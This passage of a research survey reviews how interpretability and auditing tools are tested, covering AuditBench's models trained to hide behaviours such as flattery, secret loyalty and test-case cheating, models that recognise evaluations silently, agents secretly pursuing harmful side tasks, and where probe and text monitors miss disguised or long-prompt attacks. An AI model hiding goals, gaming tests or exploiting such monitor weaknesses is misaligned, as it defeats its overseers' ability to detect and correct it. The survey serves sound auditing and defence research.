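|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, habit built into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Students, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on chats | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

A developer could report a success rate of 41% or 6% for the same oracle, depending on how the test models were trained. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are harder because they learn from a teacher's normal writing, which lacks the odd style of specially written training data.

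Other choices had less predictable effects. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Minder and colleagues recommend, doesn't always make a habit harder to find. It lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also varied with the habit, base model and interpretability method. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the baking facts, which the interpretability methods rarely found anyway. The strongest results generally required access to the model as it was before the training, which an auditor may not have.

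These experiments can't show which training method gives the right score. A student whose planted behaviour is hard to find provides a demanding test, but nobody has shown that behaviour from ordinary training is equally hard to find.

### Has the training damaged the model?

Planting a behaviour can also make a model worse in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, reports that many released models with planted behaviours follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences than the models they were made from. Some also repeat their training data unprompted. In one group from the AuditBench collection, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents.

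Commenters on the note thought "fried" was too strong. The losses on general knowledge were mostly small, and it is unreasonable to expect a model trained to be poetic to follow instructions precisely. The leaked training data is a more serious problem, since an auditor could find the behaviour by reading enough random output.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, turn such concerns into measurements. They first check that the model shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent. They then compare the model with its original on four scores, each scaled so that 1 means no detectable difference:

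| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU, divided by the original's |
| Chat quality | a judge's rating on the MT-Bench test, divided by the original's |
| Natural reasoning | $2(1 - d)$, where $d$ is how often a judge can tell which model wrote a solution to a maths problem |
| Natural activations | $1 - t$, where $t$ is the share of words decoded from the activation difference that relate to the planted behaviour |

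Scores above 1 count as 1. A judge who can only guess is right half the time, which gives a reasoning score of 1.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 80 Pando models from the car scenario without explanations. The activation difference revealed almost nothing about the rule, so the problem that Minder and colleagues found hardly affects these models. But chat quality fell to 86% of the original model's, and the judge identified the source of the reasoning 76.7% of the time, for a reasoning score of only 0.47. Wang and colleagues then retrained every model with DPO on the same rule, to the same 95% standard. Average chat quality rose to about 94% and the reasoning score to 0.88.

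Wang and colleagues then ran nine of Pando's tools and baselines on both versions and tested whether changes in the four scores predicted changes in each tool's success. For the logit lens, the scores explained an additional 25% of the variation beyond tree depth. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most knowledge and chat quality. In one depth-3 model, its accuracy rose from 56% to 76%. The scores also explained some of the change for circuit tracing, but leaving out a single model could make that result disappear.

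The procedure is noisy, so the result of a single run can be misleading. Five runs of RelP on another depth-3 model produced five different rules, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each test five times and averaged the middle three results.

Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in using tree depth to measure difficulty. The answers at the ends of the branches are random, so a tree can contain tests that make no difference. Half of the 20 depth-2 trees, and 2 of the 20 depth-3 trees, gave the same answers on the test inputs as a one-field rule. Simple rules are easier to infer, and training them into a model does less damage to its general knowledge. This produced a misleading correlation in the original Pando models, where every language-model agent did better on models with more general knowledge. Even the agent that saw only the ten cases did better, though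 the model's general knowledge could not have affected those cases. The correlations disappeared once they controlled for how well a one-field rule fits. Their comparison of the two versions avoids this problem because each rule appears in both.

In 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models, the logit lens also revealed more about the habit when the model was closer to the original model. The lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with natural reasoning. These correlations apply only when the lens is applied directly to the model, without subtracting the original model's activations. Activation oracles showed no similar pattern. The training method explains most of the pattern, since models trained with DPO scored higher both on the logit lens and on general ability. DPO may make a habit easier to detect with the lens even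 if general ability has no effect. A benchmark built only from DPO models could then favour the logit lens over activation oracles.

A third set of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, has biases that a medical model could plausibly acquire, such as recommending low doses to Asian patients. Here the direction of the correlations depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about the gender and age biases in models with better chat quality. A tester can therefore use the four scores to detect a damaged model, but not to predict whether the damage helps or hurts a given method.

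The elicitation confounder also appears in these models. When they gave a biased answer, they cited the patient's race in their written reasoning in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in 9%. An auditing agent without white-box tools also found the race bias most easily, followed by gender and then age.

### Building or choosing test models

1. **Decide what the model is for.** *Three types of model organism* separates worst-case models, which show how hard a problem could get and needn't be realistic, from models built to resemble a real case. A benchmark should state which kind it uses.
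2. **Measure the behaviour with and without its trigger.** Match the rates across any models you compare.
3. **Ask the model first.** Try direct questions, let it complete "because", and read its reasoning. Give white-box and black-box methods the same cases, and include models that explain themselves falsely or not at all.
4. **Look for traces on unrelated text.** If there are any, add unrelated data and measure again. Don't add chat data by default: in Wang and colleagues' medical models, it made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the formatting of the added chats.
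5. **Compare general ability and writing style with the original model.** Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning. They add a term that directly rewards the preferred reply, without which the age bias appeared in 17% of relevant answers instead of 63%.
6. **Weaken the training if it did too much damage.** Averaging the weights with the original's, $W = (1-q)W_{\text{original}} + qW_{\text{trained}}$, restores some ability. In one model with the age bias, the bias was as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as at 1, but too rare at 0.6 and below.
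7. **Use several training methods, behaviours and base models.** Include students of DPO-trained teachers, which are cheap to make and hard to interpret.
8. **Check how hard the planted rule really is.** Find out how well the simplest possible rule predicts the model's answers.
9. **Repeat the runs, and report whether the method needs the original model.**

Wang and colleagues warn that people could optimise for their scores without making the models more realistic. Passing these checks rules out only known faults.

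### Why failures may carry over better than successes

Zhong and colleagues argue that Pando's negative results are more informative about real audits than its positive ones. Pando's rules are short, its fields have names and the model follows the rule almost perfectly, so a method that can't find the deciding field there seems unlikely to find a hidden goal in a larger model. But a method that succeeds may depend on the features that make the task simple, or on a trace that ordinary training wouldn't leave.

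The argument works only if the planted case is easier in every way that affects the method, and this is doubtful for some of the methods that failed. The logit lens did better on the Pando models that recovered most from their training, so damage from that training may explain part of its failure. SAEs may lack a feature for a rule that a model learned in one short round of fine-tuning, yet have good features for concepts that came up throughout its original training, such as flattery. And students of DPO-trained teachers may be harder for a method than the real case.

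A tool can also fail a test because the reader of its output misses the useful information. In Pando, GPT-5.1 had to find the useful part of a circuit trace of up to about 200,000 tokens. Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores separately and found that the logit lens's scores barely depended on the rule, so the reader is unlikely to explain that tool's failure. They did not report this analysis for circuit tracing.

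## Tests inside an automated audit

Most tests on planted behaviour give the reader a fixed set of cases and one look at a tool's output. In a real audit, the investigator chooses what to ask next and may follow up a clue or miss it. Newer tests imitate this by giving the tool to an investigator agent, a language model that questions the target model over many turns and then says what behaviour it thinks the target is hiding. The tool's value is the change in success rate, often called uplift:

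$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{agent finds the behaviour with the tool}) - P(\text{agent finds it without the tool}).$$

The idea comes from a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four human teams, who weren't told the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. A team that has learned the answer can't play again, so the game is hard to use for comparing tools. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with agents, which can repeat the game as often as a tester likes.

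### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the game to 56 target models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, arguing against AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. There are four models for each behaviour, because Sheshadri and colleagues combined two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching secrecy:

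- They taught the behaviour with 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed it, or with 40,000 invented documents that described it.
- They taught secrecy by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on discreet replies, or by a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

In a blog post about the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without secrecy training, models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, while models taught with transcripts confessed on about 9%.

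The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt. There are 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 that each add a different tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator makes ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The investigator examines every target 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

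Ten guesses are enough for an agent to be right about some of the models without investigating them, if it always includes flattery and self-promotion. A tester can measure this by running the agent on ordinary Llama and counting how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours.

Every target has something to find, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms either. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in a smaller test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, though nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

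### What the tools added

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The most successful were scaffolded, meaning a second model, instead of the agent, writes a varied batch of prompts for the tool.

| Tool | What the agent gets | Compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | It can write the first words of the target's reply | No improvement |
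| User sampling | The target writes a message as if it were the user | Small improvement |
| Text completion | The target continues a raw text outside the chat format | Works especially well on models taught with documents |
| Petri, an automated auditor | 50 conversations picked from about 318 | Similar overall, but finds different behaviours |
| Scaffolded versions of the first three | Results for 20 or 100 prompts at a time | Large improvement |
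| Activation oracle | Descriptions of the target's activations | Better on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering towards confession | A normal and a steered reply | Better on 6 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering towards honesty | A normal and a steered reply | Mixed |
| SAE | Labels of active features | Mixed |
| Logit lens | Words decoded from a middle-to-late layer | Mixed |

The counts out of 14 cover only models taught with documents and given SFT secrecy training, which were the easiest to audit. White-box tools helped less on models taught with transcripts or given KTO training. Models taught with transcripts and given KTO training were the hardest to audit, and the agent often did worse on them with an extra tool than without one.

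The largest white-box gain was on the easy version of the model that argues against AI regulation. The agent never identified this behaviour by chatting, but it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle and in 3 with an SAE. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in all 16 runs. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside for developing their tools, so the white-box gain may be smaller on a model they did not use in development.

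User sampling also exposed a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data was full of such users. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With the scaffolded tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and in all 16 runs on the model trained on transcripts.

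The benchmark has only 14 behaviours, so its results depend heavily on which ones it includes. A tool that makes the agent always find one behaviour it used to miss gains $1/14$, or about 7 points. The best tools' lead of 16 to 22 points is therefore equivalent to two or three behaviours, and the 896 runs make the benchmark seem to measure a tool's value on new behaviours more precisely than it does.

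In the original AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been, and models trained on them sometimes invented a user's answer to their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. The blog post's success rate of about 37% for chat alone predates the correction, so anyone comparing a new tool with AuditBench should check which version the figures come from.

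### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool's output separately before giving the tool to the agent. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all of the output at once and made ten guesses. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew the hidden behaviour and judged whether each piece of output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on these tests didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

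**The agent underuses the tool.** It typically tried user sampling only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary questions, even when it was instructed to use the tool often. When it used prefilling, it tended to supply words that the target would probably have written anyway.

**The agent can't tell useful evidence from misleading evidence.** Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those false leads. Agents given Petri's conversations found what Petri had found, but missed behaviours they would normally have discovered by chatting with the model.

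**The agent doesn't turn evidence into the right hypothesis.** One target cheats on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given test cases. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for this kind of cheating.

The separate tests are also easier than the audit in some ways. A judge who knows the answer only has to recognise a clue. For the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle, the separate tests used a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent received output from 50 prompts, so it had more to sift through. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow with more capable agents.

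Testers can locate the problem by reading the transcripts and counting how many runs get through each step. Suppose the tool's output contains a clear clue in 80 of 100 runs, the agent mentions the clue in 50, and it names the behaviour in 20. A better tool could then fix at most the 20 runs that lacked a clear clue, while a better agent could fix the 60 that had one but didn't end with the behaviour named. To measure distraction, a tester can give the agent the tool's output for a different target. If the agent does worse than with chat alone, the extra material is taking up its time or misleading it.

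### Were the budgets equal?

One of Pando's developers objects that AuditBench gave black-box tools a larger budget. Petri held hundreds of conversations with each target, while the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools returned results for the same 50 prompts every time. If a target changes its behaviour only for users from Anthropic, and none of those prompts mentions Anthropic, its activations on them may show no sign of this. The agent couldn't run these tools on a better prompt even after it suspected something, whereas it could ask the scaffolded tools for new batches and give a hint about what to try.

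Petri is weak evidence for the objection, because it did no better overall than chat alone despite its large budget. The comparison with the scaffolded tools is more of a problem, because their lead may come partly from the freedom to choose prompts, and an SAE with the same freedom might do better.

The case for AuditBench's approach is that an auditor wants to know which tool works best in practice, and wouldn't stop at 50 questions just because another tool is slow. Giving every method the same number of inputs also wouldn't equalize computation, since some methods generate hundreds of words for each activation they read. Pando acknowledges that an unequal comparison may be justified on practical grounds, and notes that results under a shared budget would depend on how well each method's prompts were chosen.

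Giving every method the same inputs shows whether a tool adds information, while giving every method the same money or time and letting the agent choose the inputs shows which method an auditor should use. AuditBench did neither for the tools that read activations, so its results are better evidence about the particular versions it tested than about SAEs or activation oracles in general.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri auditors different resources, such as a codebase, for investigating coding agents, and found that the results can depend on this context. The runs with and without the tool being tested should therefore share the same background information.

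### Checking an activation oracle

Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, train on questions with known answers and on predicting the text before or after an activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes three problems: oracles invent details, they give answers too vague to be wrong, and they can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone who had read the text could.

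The obvious baseline is therefore a model that sees only the text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports an informal check in which the model Qwen3-8B gave 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them false. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of those were false. Asking Qwen follow-up questions worked about as well.

The scoring rule can also hide information in an oracle's output probabilities. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle that nearly always answered "no" had an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.83.

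Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps filter out made-up answers. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word that the target was hiding, 46.6% of its answers were right. They then asked ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed. The agreed answer was right in 94.3% of these cases, but they were only 19.4% of the total.

### How Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders

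Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used two copies of the target model, one as the writer of the descriptions and one as the rebuilder. They first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of the text that the target was reading, then used reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activations more accurate. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained,

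$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the rebuilt activation. The summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high FVE could mean that the two copies had developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

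They also ran five tests in which they knew some of what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests can show that an NLA is improving but not that it is needed.

#### The hidden-motive game

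The test of usefulness was another round of the auditing game, with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. The target's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. To win, the auditor had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

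The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it found the invented study quickly and the NLA added nothing.

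This uplift is real, but the setup helped the NLA somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer where earlier researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old scheme undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence. Even with this help, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time.

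#### Cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Nobody had planted an answer in that model, so the researchers used other methods to check what the NLA suggested.

An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

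In another case, the researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which trace how SAE features affect an output, showed the same thing.

Editing a description provides a causal test. While the model was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled.

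These cases show that an NLA can produce correct leads, but not how often its leads are wrong, because successful investigations are more likely to become case studies. An audit team could measure this by recording every hypothesis an NLA suggests and whether it proved correct.

#### Suspicion of being tested

NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as recognising a test if any of the 50 NLA descriptions mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the model recognised 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified as tests, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

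Because nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It was higher on tests than in ordinary use, rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away, and stayed the same or fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

The steering result is the least convincing of these, because the NLA may have detected the vector that the researchers added. Making prompts more realistic also changes their text, so a description could mention a test because the text looks like one, even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model expressed openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure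 only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

### When the explanation is invented

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that an NLA could report that a model was thinking about being evaluated when nothing in the activation corresponds to that thought. An auditor would then be monitoring thoughts the NLA had made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same possibility, because the model that writes the descriptions can draw its own conclusions.

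Their evidence supports the concern. NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and training didn't reduce it. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. They found three patterns that help in judging a claim:

- Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations.
- Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once.
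- Deleting a true claim usually made the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one did, but this was too noisy to settle individual cases.

All three come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An auditor cares about claims about what the model is thinking, and it is unknown whether all three also hold for those. Repetition could be misleading there, because neighbouring activations are similar and might lead to the same fabricated claim.

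Even a true description may not explain the behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where editing a prompt changed what a model did, and asked a judge whether the NLA's output stated the cause. The judge found that it did in only 0.6% of cases. The output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other. An auditor still has to establish the causal link by changing the prompt, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced the vodka with champagne.

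## Tests for monitoring and release decisions

An auditor can check a lead before acting on it, but software that monitors live traffic acts on each score immediately. It compares the score with a threshold, then blocks the request, sends it to a reviewer or lets it through. Most monitors that use a model's internals are probes, which add very little computation because the model already computes the activations they read. The developer needs only the correlational evidence described earlier, but the correlation has to hold in real traffic, with a false-alarm rate the developer can accept.

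### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A probe detects 90% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, this gives:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or 0.9%. In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f},$$

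where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise the result only to 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

When harmful requests are rare, average accuracy doesn't show how many of a monitor's flags are false. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful and a probe classifies 99% of both harmful and harmless requests correctly. Only about 1% of its flags would be correct, and a monitor that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%. Test sets are often half harmful and half harmless, and on such a set 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

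Whether 0.9% is good enough depends on what a flag does. Refusing 10,000 harmless requests per million would annoy many users, while sending 1% of traffic to a slower and better classifier may be a bargain. A tester therefore needs to know the following:

- the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate
- both error rates for each kind of input separately, including kinds absent from the training data
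- both error rates on long prompts and long conversations
- the cost in computing and in reviewers' time
- the delay, and whether the flag comes before the model has finished a harmful answer or action.

### High AUC, few detections

Many papers summarise a probe by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of all traffic. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. The probe catches 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

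Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more extreme example. An agent read tool output containing planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would obey them. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the AUC treats every attempt separately while a case groups ten attempts at the same task. But an operator who reviews whole tasks would care about the number of cases caught.

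Grouping also affects false alarms. If a monitor scores each of an agent's $n$ steps with a false alarm rate of $f$ per step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is $1-(1-f)^n$. This chance is 40% after ten steps if $f$ is 5%, and 39% after 50 steps if $f$ is 1%.

The threshold itself can fail on new data. Gao set one probe's threshold on 100 harmless cases to keep false alarms to 10%, and the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. Even without such a shift, low rates need a lot of data. To be 95% confident that false alarms stay below $f$, a tester needs at least

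$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

independent harmless examples. That is 59 for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Thousands of steps from the same few conversations don't count as independent.

A tester who chooses between probes by AUC can also pick the wrong one. In an exploratory run, Gao retrained a refusal-predicting probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach made detection worse at the 5% setting, so testers should measure performance at the setting the monitor will use.

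### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because students and defenders ask about many of the same things as attackers. The researchers trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, set the thresholds on separate data, and tested the probes on nine kinds of input, four of which were absent from training. The table gives some of the error rates in percent. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The disguised attacks were harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

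| Classifier | False alarms: ordinary coding | False alarms: long harmless prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in long prompts | Missed: multi-turn attacks | Missed: disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 14 | 99 | 63 | 48 |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10 | 88 | 36 | 43 |
| The same, highest-scoring tokens only | 1.9 | 44 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
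| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 9 | 3 | 26 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 21 |

On short attacks, the four probes perform similarly. On long prompts, the first two miss nearly everything, because a harmful sentence barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem but causes false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts, since among so many tokens a few will score high by chance. The selected probe averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window, which keeps both misses and false alarms low.

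Kramár and colleagues also combined the errors into one score, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe's combined error is only 2.6%, even though it misses 42% of disguised attacks. The weights are sensible for a filter on mostly harmless traffic, but anyone with different priorities needs the separate error rates.

The best arrangement used the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other 8%. Its error was lower than that of either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google used these findings when it put probes into Gemini. The findings don't solve the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the tests cover only what users send, not what Gemini writes.

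### Probes and text classifiers

The obvious alternative to a probe is a classifier that reads only the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared how well the two detect requests where a bad answer could do serious harm, such as medical questions. They trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on invented requests and tested them on six other datasets, where the probes' average AUC was above 0.91. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes requests and the best language model reading the text caught 55%, but the probe used about a millionth of the computing. Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes considerably.

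GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with its labels. They also wrote prompts to mislead the probe, which flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency". Swapping suspicious words is an easy way to test any monitor.

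Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, using about 7,000 attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set all three to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller text classifier and slightly more than the larger one, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Classifiers with equal false-alarm rates on general traffic can therefore differ in how often they flag the users most likely to be wrongly refused.

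A probe and a text classifier together did better than two text classifiers, because their errors overlapped less. In the resulting system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores each exchange as the model writes and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. The score is averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for an earlier system that used only text classifiers.

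The 0.05% refusal rate limits how many harmless users the system can refuse, but it doesn't measure how many flags were correct. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of them, 18% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic tested detection separately by having people attack the system, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

Text classifiers can also fail on unfamiliar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests two classifiers built to detect prompt injection, in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to take over a model. One had a false-alarm rate of 4.2% but missed every directly harmful request and 92% of the injections hidden in other content. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs.

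### Deception probes

People can usually label a harmful request by reading it, but labelling a lie is harder because the right label depends on what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something that their written reasoning reveals. One model assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues tested an established deception probe on models they had instructed to lie and on the 13 trained models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and honest answers, fell from 0.85 on the instructed models to 0.52 on the trained ones, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Its AUC fell only to 0.75, so the probe could still partly rank the answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated lies from honest answers. A language model that read the written reasoning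 scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were evident from the reasoning.

They also found an error in the earlier work that introduced this probe. Its code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the probe classifies a response by its average token score. Correcting the error lowered detection at a 1% false-alarm rate from 96% to 73.2% on one dataset. Testers should therefore check that the threshold and the reported detection rate use the same score.

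*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with larger probes and about 153,000 training transcripts. In its main test, agents secretly pursued a harmful task alongside the one the user had requested. For Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor, which did not see the agent's reasoning. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the text monitor Kimi K3 did in two sets of environments.

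The comparison is fair to both monitors, but the detection rates are probably optimistic. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data. In the set with longer tasks, they also asked the agent whether it had worked on "a hidden side task" before reading its activations, because vaguer questions caused false alarms. An operator won't always know to ask such a specific question. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be an obstacle in real use.

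They also tested models that truthfully deny one hidden goal and falsely deny another, so the text alone can't show which denial is a lie. For five of eight models, the probe's AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. But comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well on average.

Training data may explain many of the earlier failures. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that Gemma 3 probes that had failed on unfamiliar writing styles recovered to an average AUC of about 0.98 after training on more varied styles. But real cases of misbehaviour are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that when only one to ten are available for training, adding many harmless examples usually works better than keeping the two classes equal. This does not help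 with testing, where a probe that catches nine of ten real cases could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

### Which earlier tests a detector can skip

A detector doesn't have to explain anything, so it can skip many of the tests in earlier sections:

| Test | Does a detector need it? | Reason |
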